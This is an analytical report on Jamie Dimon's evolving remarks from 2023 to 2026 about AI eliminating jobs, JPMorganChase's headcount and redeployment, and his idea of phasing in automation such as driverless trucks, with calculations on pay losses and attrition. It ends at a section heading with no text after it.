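# Jamie Dimon on AI, job losses, retraining and phased adoption

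## What Dimon has said about AI and jobs since 2023

Jamie Dimon is the chairman and chief executive of JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States. Since 2023 he has spoken often about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, in television interviews, at conferences and in his annual letters to shareholders. He expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, and he promises to move affected staff at his bank into other work. Since late 2025 he has also said that the change may come faster than workers can adjust, and that business and government should prepare to slow its effects and help the people it hurts.

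One reason people listen to Dimon is the size of his bank. It earned $57.0 billion on revenue of $185.6 billion in 2025, according to his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026), and Business Today (2026) put its staff at 318,512. The bank spends about $2 billion a year on AI and has about 2,000 people working on AI systems, according to *Jamie Dimon warns leaders not to ‘put their head in the sand’* (Roytburg, 2025). Few people who make forecasts about office work employ as many office workers as he does. Dimon also buys AI rather than selling it, so he has less reason than an AI developer to exaggerate its powers. But his shareholders like savings, while staff and politicians dislike layoffs, so it helps to notice which group he is addressing.

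Displacement is the loss of a worker's current role to technology, whether or not the worker finds another job. Headcount is the number of people a company employs at a given date, and attrition is the fall in staff when a company does not replace people who leave or retire. A company can therefore displace many workers while its headcount stays the same, or shrink without dismissing anyone. Redeployment moves a displaced employee to another job in the same company. Retraining teaches a worker the skills for a different job, inside the company or elsewhere. Phased adoption means introducing a labour-saving technology over years so that workers can retire, retrain or move, and income assistance means payments that replace part of a displaced worker's lost earnings. Several of Dimon's remarks draw on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US federal programme of training and income support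 for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade.

### 2023 and 2024: a deep breath

Dimon gave his early view on Bloomberg television on 2 October 2023 (the date is from Verdict). Fox Business' *JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon on whether AI will replace some jobs* reports that he answered "Of course, yeah" when asked whether it would. "People have to take a deep breath, OK? Technology's always replaced jobs," he said. Among the benefits, he said that today's children would live to 100, would not have cancer, and would probably work three and a half days a week. The dangers he named were criminals and hostile states using AI for cyberattacks and war, not unemployment. He said that if AI replaced jobs at his own bank, "we hope to redeploy people".

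That calm was common at the time. Fox Business reported a World Economic Forum finding from the same summer that half of companies expected AI to create job growth, while a quarter expected job losses. JPMorganChase had advertised more than 3,500 AI-related roles between February and April, according to figures from the consultancy Evident that Verdict cited.

Six months later, in his April 2024 letter to JPMorganChase shareholders, Dimon compared AI to the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet. He wrote that AI "may reduce certain job categories or roles, but it may create others", and promised to "aggressively retrain and redeploy" affected employees. He said he did not know the "precise rate" at which AI would change the business or society. He mentioned regulators because the bank had to manage AI's risks under their supervision, but he did not ask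 the government to do anything for displaced workers.

### October 2025 to March 2026: the warning hardens

By the autumn of 2025, Dimon had dropped the word "may". "It is going to affect jobs," he told Bloomberg television in London on 7 October, adding, according to Roytburg's report, that "there will be jobs that it eliminates". A week later, at a Fortune magazine summit in Washington, he said more bluntly that AI "will eliminate jobs" and that people should "stop sticking their head in the sand". He cited tractors and cars as precedents.

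He also described a harm that he had left out in 2023. He said a company could not put people out on the street when their old job had paid $150,000 a year and the next one paid $30,000, or "you'll have a revolution". The worker in this example finds another job but takes an 80% pay cut, which an unemployment rate would not show. Gerut (2025), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says AI will eliminate jobs*, listed the remedies he had in mind: training for new technical jobs, income assistance, early retirement and large-scale retraining. The phrase "massive job displacement" in her article is her own, and Dimon's quoted remarks contain no estimate of how many jobs would go.

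In November he again raised the idea of a shorter week, guessing that people in developed countries would be working three and a half days a week in 20, 30 or 40 years (Fortune, 2025). Burleigh (2026) reported that he settled on 30 years in a CBS interview the following spring, and that he also expected future generations to have more jobs than ever.

Dimon's forecast of a three-and-a-half-day week requires only modest productivity growth. Going from five days to three and a half cuts working time by 30 per cent, so output per day has to rise by about 43 per cent to keep production the same. That is roughly 1.2 per cent a year over 30 years, or 1.8 per cent over 20. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the Second World War, yet the standard week has stayed at around five days for most of that time, because people and employers took the gains as pay, profit and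 goods. Dimon needs to explain why the gains would come as days off this time, and why everyone would get them, more than he needs to explain the technology. The same saving in labour could give everyone a shorter week, or leave some people working five days and others without jobs. His forecast leaves open which to expect in the decades before it comes true.

He remained unworried about the near term. In December 2025 he told Fox News that businesses were hiring cautiously, but not because of AI, and that he doubted it would reduce jobs dramatically in the next year. He said AI was even creating work, since data centres need builders and fibre-optic cable. Ma (2025), in *Jamie Dimon says even though AI will eliminate some jobs*, reported those remarks together with a new proposal that, if AI moved too quickly for workers to adapt, government and companies should "phase it in a way that we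 don't damage a lot of people". As a warning, Dimon cited trade assistance, saying that the country should have done more when a plant closure damaged a town. In 2024 he had offered redeployment by one employer to its own staff, but he was now describing a problem for the whole society.

Through the winter, Dimon continued to describe the danger from AI as uncertain. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "you're not going to slow it down" and that the useful question was what plans to have ready "if it does something terrible". In late February he told investors, "I'm not predicting it will be a problem," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Disrupt Millions of Jobs, Warns JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon* (2026). He argued that the time to plan is before the losses begin, using America's truck drivers as an example. NDTV reported that he was addressing both business and government,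 and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*, also read his remarks as a call to worry in advance.

On 24 March, on a panel with an executive from the software company Palantir, Dimon suggested that government could offer incentives to employers that retrain workers, or provide benefits to employees whom AI had harmed, according to Downs (2026), in *Dimon warns on AI job losses, calls for government-business incentives*. He still spoke of unemployment as a possibility: "[If] all of a sudden it creates unemployment, that's a big problem for society."

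### April 2026: the letter, set beside the one from 2024

Dimon's shareholder letters are a better guide than his interviews to what he has changed his mind about, because sharp phrases get attention in interviews. His letter of 6 April 2026 discusses many of the same topics as the one from two years earlier.

Much of Dimon's position is the same in 2026. He says that AI will eliminate some jobs and create others, and that the bank will adopt it whatever happens and redeploy the people it affects. He now names some of the new work, in cybersecurity and in AI itself, and points to unfilled, well-paid jobs in both offices and trades. He again predicts that AI "will eventually reduce the workweek in the developed world", but doesn't say by how much.

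Dimon sounds more certain about job losses than he did in 2024. He wrote then that AI "may" reduce certain roles, and in April 2026 he writes that it "will definitely eliminate some jobs, while it enhances others." This commits him to little, because few people still disputed that AI would eliminate some jobs, and he had already said "of course" to it in 2023. Speed matters more for policy, and he writes only of "a possibility" that AI will be deployed faster than workers can move into new jobs.

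His use of history has changed more. In 2024 he cited electricity and the internet to show how important AI might be, but by 2026 he was citing them to show how slow earlier changes were. He writes that AI adoption "will likely be far faster" than those technologies, which "took decades to roll out", and that in earlier transformations "labor had time to adjust and retrain". That difference in speed is why a familiar process could become an emergency. If AI spreads at the old pace, his reassurance of 2023 still holds, and people will find other jobs as technology replaces theirs, as they always have.

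Dimon has given government a larger role as his worry about job losses has grown. He now writes that business and government can encourage retraining, income assistance, early retirement and relocation for people whose jobs AI threatens. He links this to his wider proposals on work skills and on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal tax benefit that tops up low wages.

### Is AI really faster than electricity?

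The history of electricity and tractors supports Dimon's view. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. Tractors reached farms in large numbers in the 1910s but did not fully replace working horses until the middle of the century.

The internet is a harder case because its adoption time depends on the starting date. Dimon dates its invention to 1969, and adoption did take decades from then. But commercial use took off only in the mid-1990s, and about half of American adults were online by 2000. The starting date matters for AI too. Dimon says JPMorganChase has been developing AI systems since 2012, so someone counting from then could also call AI slow. A fair comparison starts when ordinary people could first use each technology. By that measure, the gap in adoption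 speed between AI and electricity is enormous, but the gap between AI and the internet is much smaller than Dimon implies in his letter.

The bank's own experience shows most clearly how fast AI is being adopted. In April 2024 Dimon wrote that it was still "exploring" generative AI, the kind that produces text and code. Eighteen months later Roytburg reported that roughly 150,000 employees used its in-house system every day. Fortune's November article gives that number as weekly users, but by either count close to half of the staff had taken it up. Investment has also grown quickly. Dimon's 2026 letter puts capital spending by the five biggest data-centre companies at $450 billion in 2025 and about $725 billion in 2026. The bank is not representative of the American economy, since most employers do not have $2 billion a year to spend on AI.

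The larger difficulty is that companies can adopt a technology without cutting jobs. Half of a bank's staff can start using a chatbot within a year and a half without half the bank's work disappearing. Factories gained little from attaching an electric motor to their old machinery. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole plant around electric power, which was slow. Dimon seems aware of something similar with AI. In October 2025 he said that better procedures could reduce headcount, but that it was still hard to put a value on saving someone two hours in a working day.

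Few such job losses had followed by the end of 2025. The recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI that year, according to Fortune's January 2026 article, or about one for every 3,000 of the roughly 160 million people at work in the United States. But the annual figure had risen several times over. The 2025 cuts made up more than 75 per cent of all the AI-related cuts reported since 2023, which leaves fewer than about 18,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined.

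I would not lean hard on this count in either direction, and neither should Dimon's critics.

The count depends on employers giving AI as the reason for job cuts, so it leaves out companies that quietly leave posts empty. Some companies that wanted to cut staff anyway may also blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales. The count stops before 2026.

AI may reduce jobs more through attrition than through layoffs. In November 2026 J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, part of Dimon's bank, published a scenario in which AI puts 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk worldwide over five years, or 1.3 per cent of that workforce a year. Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* explains that many of these posts might go unfilled. If two-thirds of the effect fell on the United States, about 3 million American jobs a year would be at risk, more than fifty times the Challenger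 count for 2025. The bank thought it more likely that AI would change the tasks within jobs. The evidence for AI's fast spread is strong, but on these figures fast displacement across the economy was still a scenario. That fits the cautious "possibility" in Dimon's letter better than it fits talk of revolution, and it fits even less well with the "massive unemployment" that Fortune quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as expecting.

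### July 2026: "stop being breathless"

Dimon's tone then became calmer, though not consistently. In Shanghai on 21 May, he said of AI's effect on his own bank, "I think it will reduce our jobs down the road," the Miami Herald reported. On 14 July, he told analysts that AI had already cut jobs by as much as 40 per cent in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*.

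The next day, speaking with Senator Dave McCormick at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, Dimon described a smaller effect on jobs. "I think people should stop being breathless over it," he said. He said AI had created a lot of jobs at the bank and had "reduced jobs a little bit" in some areas. Both descriptions can be true, since a deep cut in a small unit is a small cut in a workforce of more than 300,000. But he gave the 40 per cent figure to analysts, who want to hear about efficiency, and the milder description to an audience with a senator on the stage.

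Fox Business' *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* shows him largely returning to his 2023 position. He told people to "take a deep breath", the same phrase he had used on Bloomberg almost three years earlier. He said that "we don't really know" what AI will do to the workforce, and that technology always creates new jobs. He also complained that "we're kind of scaring the whole world" faster than was justified, though he himself had warned of a revolution nine months before.

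Dimon still warned that companies might adopt AI "too fast", so that middle-class jobs disappeared before the people in them could retrain. His remedy was more modest than in the spring, when he had also asked for income assistance and government incentives. He now spoke of work skills, "the exact same thing we should be doing anyway", and of redeployment at his own bank. He said planning around jobs would protect the country against losing them too quickly, "if, in fact, it ever happened".

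In November 2026, Dimon compared using the most advanced AI for cyber defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*. In his July remarks, he predicted that AI would eliminate some jobs and create others, and that trouble would start only if jobs disappeared much faster than new ones appeared. He did not say in any of these statements how fast would be too fast.

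## What AI has done to jobs at JPMorgan

JPMorganChase employs more people than it did when Dimon started talking about AI and jobs in 2023. It had 293,723 employees at the end of 2022, according to its annual reports. At the end of June 2026 it had 320,560, about 9 per cent more, according to its results filing of 14 July 2026 (JPMorgan Chase, 2026). AI may still have removed a good deal of work inside the bank.

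| Date | Employees | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 293,723 | |
| December 2023 | 309,926 | +16,203 (5.5%) |
| December 2024 | 317,233 | +7,307 (2.4%) |
| December 2025 | 318,512 | +1,279 (0.4%) |
| June 2026 | 320,560 | +2,048 (0.6%, in six months) |

Headcount growth slowed sharply after 2023. The purchase of First Republic, a failed Californian bank, had swelled that year's figure, but even without it, net hiring had almost stopped by 2025. JPMorgan Chase's *Financial Highlights* put revenue 15 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, while staff grew by less than 3 per cent. AI may not explain the gap, because a bank's revenue also rises with share prices and inflation, neither of which requires many extra staff. Net hiring then picked up in the first half of 2026, while the bank's use of AI was still spreading, which counts against the idea that AI caused the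 slowdown.

### What Dimon and his executives predicted

Marianne Lake, who then ran the consumer bank, made the most precise forecast. She told investors in May 2025 that the number of operations staff, who process accounts and payments behind the scenes, would fall by about a tenth over five years. Outsiders could in principle check that forecast.

At Davos in January 2026, Dimon guessed that JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years. He didn't say how many fewer, so a drop of a few hundred by 2031 would make him right. In May he said the bank would probably hire fewer bankers and more AI specialists, The Next Web reported. That change in the mix of staff could happen whether the total rises or falls.

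Then in July, while contrasting saving money with doing more for customers, he said "the headcount won't go down". If the bank spends what AI saves on extra service, it will need people to provide that service. The remark therefore describes what he wants to do with the savings, and it would be unfair to treat it as a five-year forecast. Even so, taken alone it contradicts his Davos remark, which implied a smaller bank, and he gave no number either time.

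On the July earnings call, an analyst asked Dimon when AI might slow the growth of the bank's expenses. He replied that growth might slow in 2027 or 2028 (JPMorgan Chase, 2026). Pay is a large part of those expenses, so if he is right, staff numbers up to mid-2026 are too early to test the Davos guess.

### Which jobs grew and which shrank

JPMorgan's total headcount held steady, but the mix of jobs changed. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, said at JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), an investor event in February 2026, that the bank had added staff in client-facing roles and, "very modestly", in some technology roles over the previous year. Operations and support functions had shrunk. In the consumer bank, the number of accounts per operations employee had risen by 6 per cent.

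That 6 per cent does not directly measure job losses, because the number of accounts was growing too. Lake told the same event that the consumer bank's customer numbers had grown by about 3 per cent in 2025. If accounts grew at the same rate, operations staff in the consumer bank fell by roughly 3 per cent. Five years at that pace would cut them by about 13 per cent, a little more than Lake had forecast. The estimate is rough, since customers and accounts may grow at different rates, but it suggests that the bank could meet her forecast by continuing at the same pace, without a sudden leap in technology.

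It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Barnum also described an older kind of discipline, which the bank called "living within our means". Managers were to stop treating a new hire as the default answer to every problem, though he said it was never a hiring freeze. A policy like that shrinks back offices with or without AI, because people leave and their managers have to justify replacing them. Barnum put this year's efficiencies in the technology budget at about $600 million, only some of them due to AI, against total technology spending of $19.8 billion.

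For 2026 he relaxed the rule. The bank budgeted for more technology staff to build new products and planned to open more than 160 branches, which helps explain why headcount rose again.

### "Discrete areas"

Dimon gave his most widely repeated figure about JPMorgan on the July call, in answer to a question from Saul Martinez of HSBC. Martinez pointed out that the payments company Block had cut 40 per cent of its workforce and had argued that AI tools let it run much leaner. He asked whether a bank could do something similar.

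Dimon said he expected "huge efficiency" in certain parts of the company. He said the bank had almost 1,000 uses for AI, about 50 of them really important, in work such as fraud detection, marketing and reading documents. He said the bank was preparing to retrain people. It had already cut jobs "by 30% or 40%" in what he called "discrete areas", he said, and had offered most of the people affected work elsewhere in the bank.

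The Next Web reported in its headline that AI had "already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs in some JPMorgan divisions". Dimon was referring to discrete areas, which could be as small as a single team that checks one kind of form, while "divisions" suggests businesses like investment banking or credit cards, with tens of thousands of people. The headline also attributes the cuts to AI more firmly than Dimon did. He was answering a question about AI, so the link is a fair inference, but in the same answer he said the bank had been pursuing this kind of efficiency for 25 years with mainframes and other tools.

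The bank's own figures rule out the largest reading. Dimon said on the same call that about 150,000 people work in its operating centres and call centres. Cutting 30 per cent of them would remove 45,000 jobs, yet the bank's total headcount rose by 3,400 in the year to June 2026. For both to happen in that year, the bank would have needed to hire more than 48,000 extra people elsewhere. But if a unit of 500 people lost 40 per cent of its jobs, the loss would be 200 jobs, or about 0.06 per cent of the bank's workforce, which is too small to detect in the quarterly figures.

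Dimon did not name the areas, give the number of people affected or say over what period the cuts took place. He also did not say how many of the displaced staff accepted the jobs they were offered, or what those jobs paid. The missing pay figures matter most, because when Dimon warned in 2025 of a revolution, his example was a worker whose next job paid a fifth as much as the last one. A displaced employee who accepts a much worse job inside the bank counts as successfully redeployed, despite suffering the kind of loss Dimon warned about.

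### How redeployment works

JPMorgan has published more detail about its redeployment plans than about their results. In the question session of JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update*, Dimon said the bank had "huge redeployment plans" and that executives had decided that day to "up" them a little. He said AI had already displaced some employees and that the bank had offered them other jobs. He added that they were usually well trained and talented, so the bank had its own reasons to keep them.

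JPMorgan Chase's chief operating officer, Jennifer Piepszak, wrote in her 2026 letter, *Future-Ready by Design*, that the bank would continue to retrain and redeploy people as productivity rose, and would reinvest the freed capacity in growth. She wrote that fewer staff would "likely be the outcome in certain jobs", but that "the goal is not fewer headcount". She added that the bank fills thousands of roles every year, a large share of them with existing employees. It also pays for AI training and helps with tuition fees.

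Internal moves on that scale make the promise believable for a company of this size. Attrition also helps. If, for illustration, one in ten employees left each year, about 32,000 jobs would open up, and the bank could move several thousand displaced people into them without dismissing anyone.

Redeploying someone into a vacancy can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose AI takes over a clerk's work, a colleague in another department retires, and the clerk moves into the retired colleague's post. Nobody has been laid off, but the bank employs one person fewer. An outside applicant who would otherwise have got the post misses out, and layoff figures don't include that loss. The bank was growing in early 2026, so it was clearly still recruiting from outside. If growth stopped, the same policy would protect current staff but leave fewer openings for people looking for their first job.

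The jobs the bank is adding also don't always suit the people whose jobs are going. It is losing jobs in operations and support while adding advisers, bankers, branch staff and some technologists. Someone from an operations centre might move into a nearby branch without much trouble, but a new branch may be several states away, and becoming a private banker or an AI engineer takes years. An offer of work in another part of the bank could therefore be easy or very hard to take up.

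### Fifteen thousand jobs' worth of time

In February, Dimon also said that the 150,000 weekly users of the bank's in-house AI system thought it saved them each four hours a day, which the transcript corrects to four hours a week. At four hours a day, the saving would equal the work of 75,000 people and could be read as a forecast of large cuts.

At four hours a week, the sum is:

150,000 users × 4 hours = 600,000 hours a week

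600,000 hours ÷ 40 hours per job = 15,000 full-time jobs

That is nearly 5 per cent of the bank's workforce. Dimon said the bank does not count it as reduced headcount. The bank also leaves the saving out of its estimates of net present value (what a project's future gains are worth today, after costs) because he considers the figure "too vague".

He has good reason to be cautious, because the four hours saved are users' own estimates, and people are poor judges of how long their work takes. Someone may remember that AI drafted a report in ten minutes but forget the half hour they spent correcting it.

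Even if the estimate is exact, each user saves only a tenth of a working week. To turn that saving into a job cut, a manager has to redistribute ten people's work among nine, which is difficult if the ten do different things or work in different places. Otherwise, employees use the time to do more work, work more carefully or leave earlier.

At JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update*, Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, described an AI tool her division had built with 80 ready-made prompts. It was made for 200 people in controls, who check whether the bank is following its rules and had to read and compare documents of more than 50 pages. By February the tool had spread to 3,000 people across the company, and the bank had identified at least 3,000 more who could use it. Erdoes said it took away "no-joy-work" and freed employees for more valuable tasks. She gave no figure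 for jobs cut, and there may have been none if reading these documents is only part of each person's job.

Jobs are at greater risk where people spend the whole day on one task. If 100 people only sort the same kind of document and AI does 40 per cent of the sorting, the manager can run the unit with 60. That would explain how the bank could cut some areas by 30 or 40 per cent while a much larger saving of time elsewhere did not reduce headcount. It would also mean that displacement depends less on the total number of hours saved than on how those hours are spread across staff.

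### Who keeps the savings?

Dimon keeps telling investors not to expect AI to make the bank much more profitable. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," he said on the July call. Every bank will have it, including small ones, which can buy it from technology suppliers such as Fiserv and FIS. As AI cuts every bank's costs, competition forces them to pass the savings on through lower prices or better service. If banks could keep such savings, he said, 20 years of computerisation would have given JPMorganChase profit margins of 80 per cent.

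History broadly supports him. Share trading, once slow and expensive, now takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and customers got much of the benefit. But two of his colleagues made bolder claims for the bank in February. Erdoes said it would be an "end game winner" in AI. Troy Rohrbaugh, then co-head of the commercial and investment bank, said its size let it earn more from small efficiencies than others could. If they are right, the bank will keep part of the savings for some time, even if competition eventually takes the rest. Dimon also allowed for this, saying the bank could be "kind of" ahead of others.

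His argument is about profits, and it doesn't settle what happens to jobs. That depends on how the savings reach the customer.

JPMorgan could pass its savings from AI on to customers as lower prices. In the second quarter of 2026, its consumer bank took in $20.3 billion and spent $4.7 billion on pay, according to the July filing. If AI let it do the same work with 20 per cent fewer people, it would save about $0.9 billion, which is less than 5 per cent of what it takes in. Even if customers got all of that, the bank would need 25 per cent more business to keep its current staff busy, and hardly anyone would open a second current account because the first became slightly cheaper. The bank could win customers from its rivals, but then the rivals would need fewer people. For banking as a whole, lower prices funded by AI savings almost certainly mean fewer jobs in the work that banks do now.

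Better service is more promising for employees. If competition pushes banks to offer more advisers, more branches and quicker answers, the money saved in the back office pays for staff who serve customers. Dimon means this when he talks about doing a better job for customers, and the bank's spending so far fits it. Expenses in the second quarter were 15 per cent higher than a year earlier, partly because of hiring in client-facing roles and rising pay. Barnum gave the same two reasons, along with higher business volumes, for a 12 per cent rise in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October call.

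But Dimon's promise to redeploy people has not been tested in a recession. The year 2026 was unusually good, and he said in July that conditions were close to as good as they get. Banks can afford to spend savings on better service when revenue is growing at double-digit rates. In a recession, a bank that had used AI to cut staff could undercut one that had used it to hire advisers, and the pressure Dimon describes would then work against his own employees.

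### Other banks are already smaller

Some of JPMorganChase's rivals have been cutting jobs. The Next Web reported that the largest Wall Street banks together shed 15,000 jobs in a single quarter earlier in 2026 while making record profits. Not all of those cuts were due to AI. Citigroup announced in January 2024 that it would cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026 as part of a reorganisation to simplify the company. Wells Fargo had about 275,000 employees in 2020 and has been shrinking since, after a scandal over fake accounts and years of high costs. Both reductions began before generative AI could do much of a bank's work, though it may now help them continue. JPMorganChase, by contrast, added 1,567 people in the first quarter of 2026 and 481 in the second.

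## How Dimon would phase automation in

JPMorganChase can offer displaced staff other work because it fills thousands of vacancies a year. A whole occupation that lost its work at once would have no such supply of vacancies, and Dimon has proposed phased adoption for that case. He explained the idea on 21 January 2026 in an on-stage interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

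### The exchange at Davos

In the World Economic Forum transcript, which is rough in places, Minton Beddoes asked whether half of entry-level office jobs would go within five years. Dimon said he didn't know about that. He said companies would deploy AI whatever happened, because "your competitors are gonna use it and countries are gonna use it". But he said it might go too fast for society, and then business and government would have to step in together.

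She asked what governments should be doing already. He said they should have plans for retraining, relocation and income assistance. He then gave a thought experiment in which AI could run all 2 million commercial trucks in the United States at the push of a button, saving lives and time and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Drivers earning $150,000 a year would lose their jobs, and their next ones might pay $25,000. He said the country should not make the change all at once, because "you'll have civil unrest," but should "phase it in."

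When Minton Beddoes asked how he would phase automation in, Dimon said to tell companies they couldn't lay off 2 million truckers tomorrow. She asked whether he wanted the government to tell him he couldn't lay off a lot of people at JPMorgan. "We would agree," he said, if it was necessary "to save society".

She then asked again whether government should tell companies not to lay people off, and this time he said no. He wanted it done "at more of a local level", with incentives to retrain people. He said someone might ask a company like his to slow down and give people income assistance, and "we could do stuff like that".

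Dimon accepted a ban on layoffs as a last resort but then rejected it as ordinary policy. His "no" might have applied only to national government, but he probably meant orders to companies as well, since he immediately turned to incentives. He also said in one answer that "you're not gonna slow it down" and in the next that his bank could slow it down. These statements are consistent only if he thinks nobody can stop the technology from advancing but an employer can still choose how quickly to cut jobs.

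### Did he call for a ban?

Fortune ran two articles about the exchange. Umoh (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene in AI-driven mass layoffs*, included his condition and his preference for local arrangements. The next day, Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, quoted the condition about saving society, but "welcomes" in the headline is too strong for something Dimon would accept only in an emergency. Fore also quoted him as saying "I have a plan to retrain people". In the transcript those words have no "I" and answer a question about what governments should do, so adding it turns advice to governments into a promise from the bank.

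On 23 February, Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Dimon about the idea of banning AI layoffs. "I wasn't talking about banning layoffs," Dimon replied, according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript. He said he had been discussing public policy, not his own company. That isn't quite right, because Minton Beddoes had asked about JPMorgan by name and Dimon had answered "we would agree", a concession the headline exaggerated.

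In his February version of the example, the drivers earned $120,000 on average and their next job was stocking shelves. For example, he said, "maybe you would phase it in over five years", which would give people time to retire, move or retrain. He offered this as planning, not as a forecast. He gave no rule for when a phase-in should begin and did not say who would enforce it. He told the analysts to write down what they thought the policy should be.

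Poonawala also raised the worry that mass layoffs could lead to defaults on credit cards and car loans, and Dimon agreed that they could. A bank that lends to the people losing their jobs has a commercial as well as a civic reason to want displacement to go slowly.

### The truck drivers in numbers

Dimon is right about the number of drivers but greatly overstates their pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 2,062,040 drivers of heavy trucks in May 2025, with median pay of $28.19 an hour, or about $58,600 for a full-time year. A year earlier, only a tenth earned more than $78,800, according to the bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. These figures exclude the self-employed, some of whom own their trucks and may take in $150,000 before paying for fuel and repairs. Dimon also understates the pay in the drivers' next job. People who stock shelves and fill orders earned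 a median of $17.95 an hour, or about $37,300 a year.

| Basis | Pay now | Next job | Loss per driver | Loss for all drivers, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimon, January | $150,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $250 billion |
| Dimon, February | $120,000 | $25,000 | $95,000 | $190 billion |
| Official driver pay, Dimon's next job | $58,600 | $25,000 | $33,600 | $69 billion |
| Official pay for both jobs | $58,600 | $37,300 | $21,300 | $44 billion |

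The totals are approximate because they treat every driver as earning the median. Using official pay figures for both jobs, the loss is less than a fifth of what Dimon's January figures imply. A driver would still lose 36 per cent of his pay, which could mean his family loses its house, but that is far less than the 83 per cent in Dimon's warning of civil unrest.

The official figures leave out the effect of many drivers looking for work at once, which supports Dimon's case. About 2.8 million Americans stock shelves and fill orders. If 2 million former drivers applied for that work in the same month, they would push its pay down, and many of them would not find jobs. If they entered the job market over five years instead, 400,000 would arrive each year, and more of them could find something better. This is a stronger argument for phasing than the pay gap Dimon cites, because the speed of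 the change causes part of the loss.

### Jensen Huang and the next job

Much depends on what the next job is. On the same day at Davos, Jensen Huang argued that there would be plenty of good jobs. Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, so he has a strong interest in people welcoming the technology. He spoke in a separate session with Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and did not mention Dimon.

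In Digital Watch's transcript of *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026), Huang said that AI needed the largest construction programme in history. Power plants, chip factories and data centres all need electricians, plumbers and steelworkers, and he said their pay had nearly doubled, to six figures for some. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026) noted that he dismissed longer-term concerns.

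Huang also distinguished the tasks in a job from its purpose. Ten years ago, many people expected AI to replace radiologists because it could read scans. He said AI now reads scans everywhere, yet there are more radiologists, because faster reading lets hospitals treat more patients and hire more staff. He expected the same in nursing, and said the United States was 5 million nurses short. That number can't be right, since the country employs only a little over 3 million registered nurses.

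The radiology example holds only because patients were already waiting and a doctor still had to see them. Cheaper freight might likewise mean more freight, but a driverless truck needs no driver however much it carries. The purpose of the driver's job is to deliver goods, and the truck would do that too. Some work would remain in inspecting trailers and securing loads, though probably not enough for 2 million people.

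Fink raised a case closer to JPMorgan's when he said the economy might need more plumbers but would probably need fewer financial analysts and lawyers. This was part of a long question about developing countries, and Huang's answer addressed only developing countries.

The construction jobs Huang points to affect Dimon's calculation, because a driver who became a well-paid electrician would lose nothing in the long run. But an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as the phase-in Dimon suggested. If Huang is right about where the jobs are, drivers would need time to train for them, which is a reason to phase automation in.

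### Would five years be enough?

Many drivers would leave during those five years anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 237,600 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers from 2024 to 2034, excluding those created when drivers only change employer. Growth in the occupation accounts for about 9,000 of these openings. The other 229,000 or so come from drivers retiring or moving to different work, roughly a tenth of all drivers each year.

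A five-year phase-in removes 400,000 jobs a year. If companies stopped hiring new drivers, attrition would cover about half of that in the first year, but a smaller workforce has fewer leavers. At a steady tenth a year:

2.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 million drivers at the start of each year = 6.0 million

10% of 6.0 million = 600,000 leavers over five years

The remaining 1.4 million would still lose their jobs. Over ten years, by the same calculation, 1.1 million would leave on their own and 900,000 would be displaced. Drivers might leave sooner if they knew the work was ending, or stay longer if they expected a payout. Either way, five years is too short for most of the job cuts to come from attrition, and the outcome would depend on the retraining and income assistance that Dimon also wants.

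Driverless trucking is still far from this pace. Aurora, the American company that has gone furthest, expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. In July, FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Aurora's manufacturing partner was aiming to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then. The haulage company Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected its revenue to grow by 150 per cent in 2027 from its late-2026 level.

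Federal rules let a human drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, so one driverless truck might replace two drivers. At that ratio, 1,000 trucks a year would displace 2,000 people, fewer than 1 per cent of those who leave the occupation each year anyway. Displacing 400,000 a year would take 200,000 new trucks a year. If production doubled every year from the 2026 target, it would take almost eight years to reach that number. For now, companies are automating trucks far more slowly than Dimon's timetable would allow. His example is a poor guide to how fast AI moves, but it suggests there is time for the planning he asks for.

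### Why a company won't slow down alone

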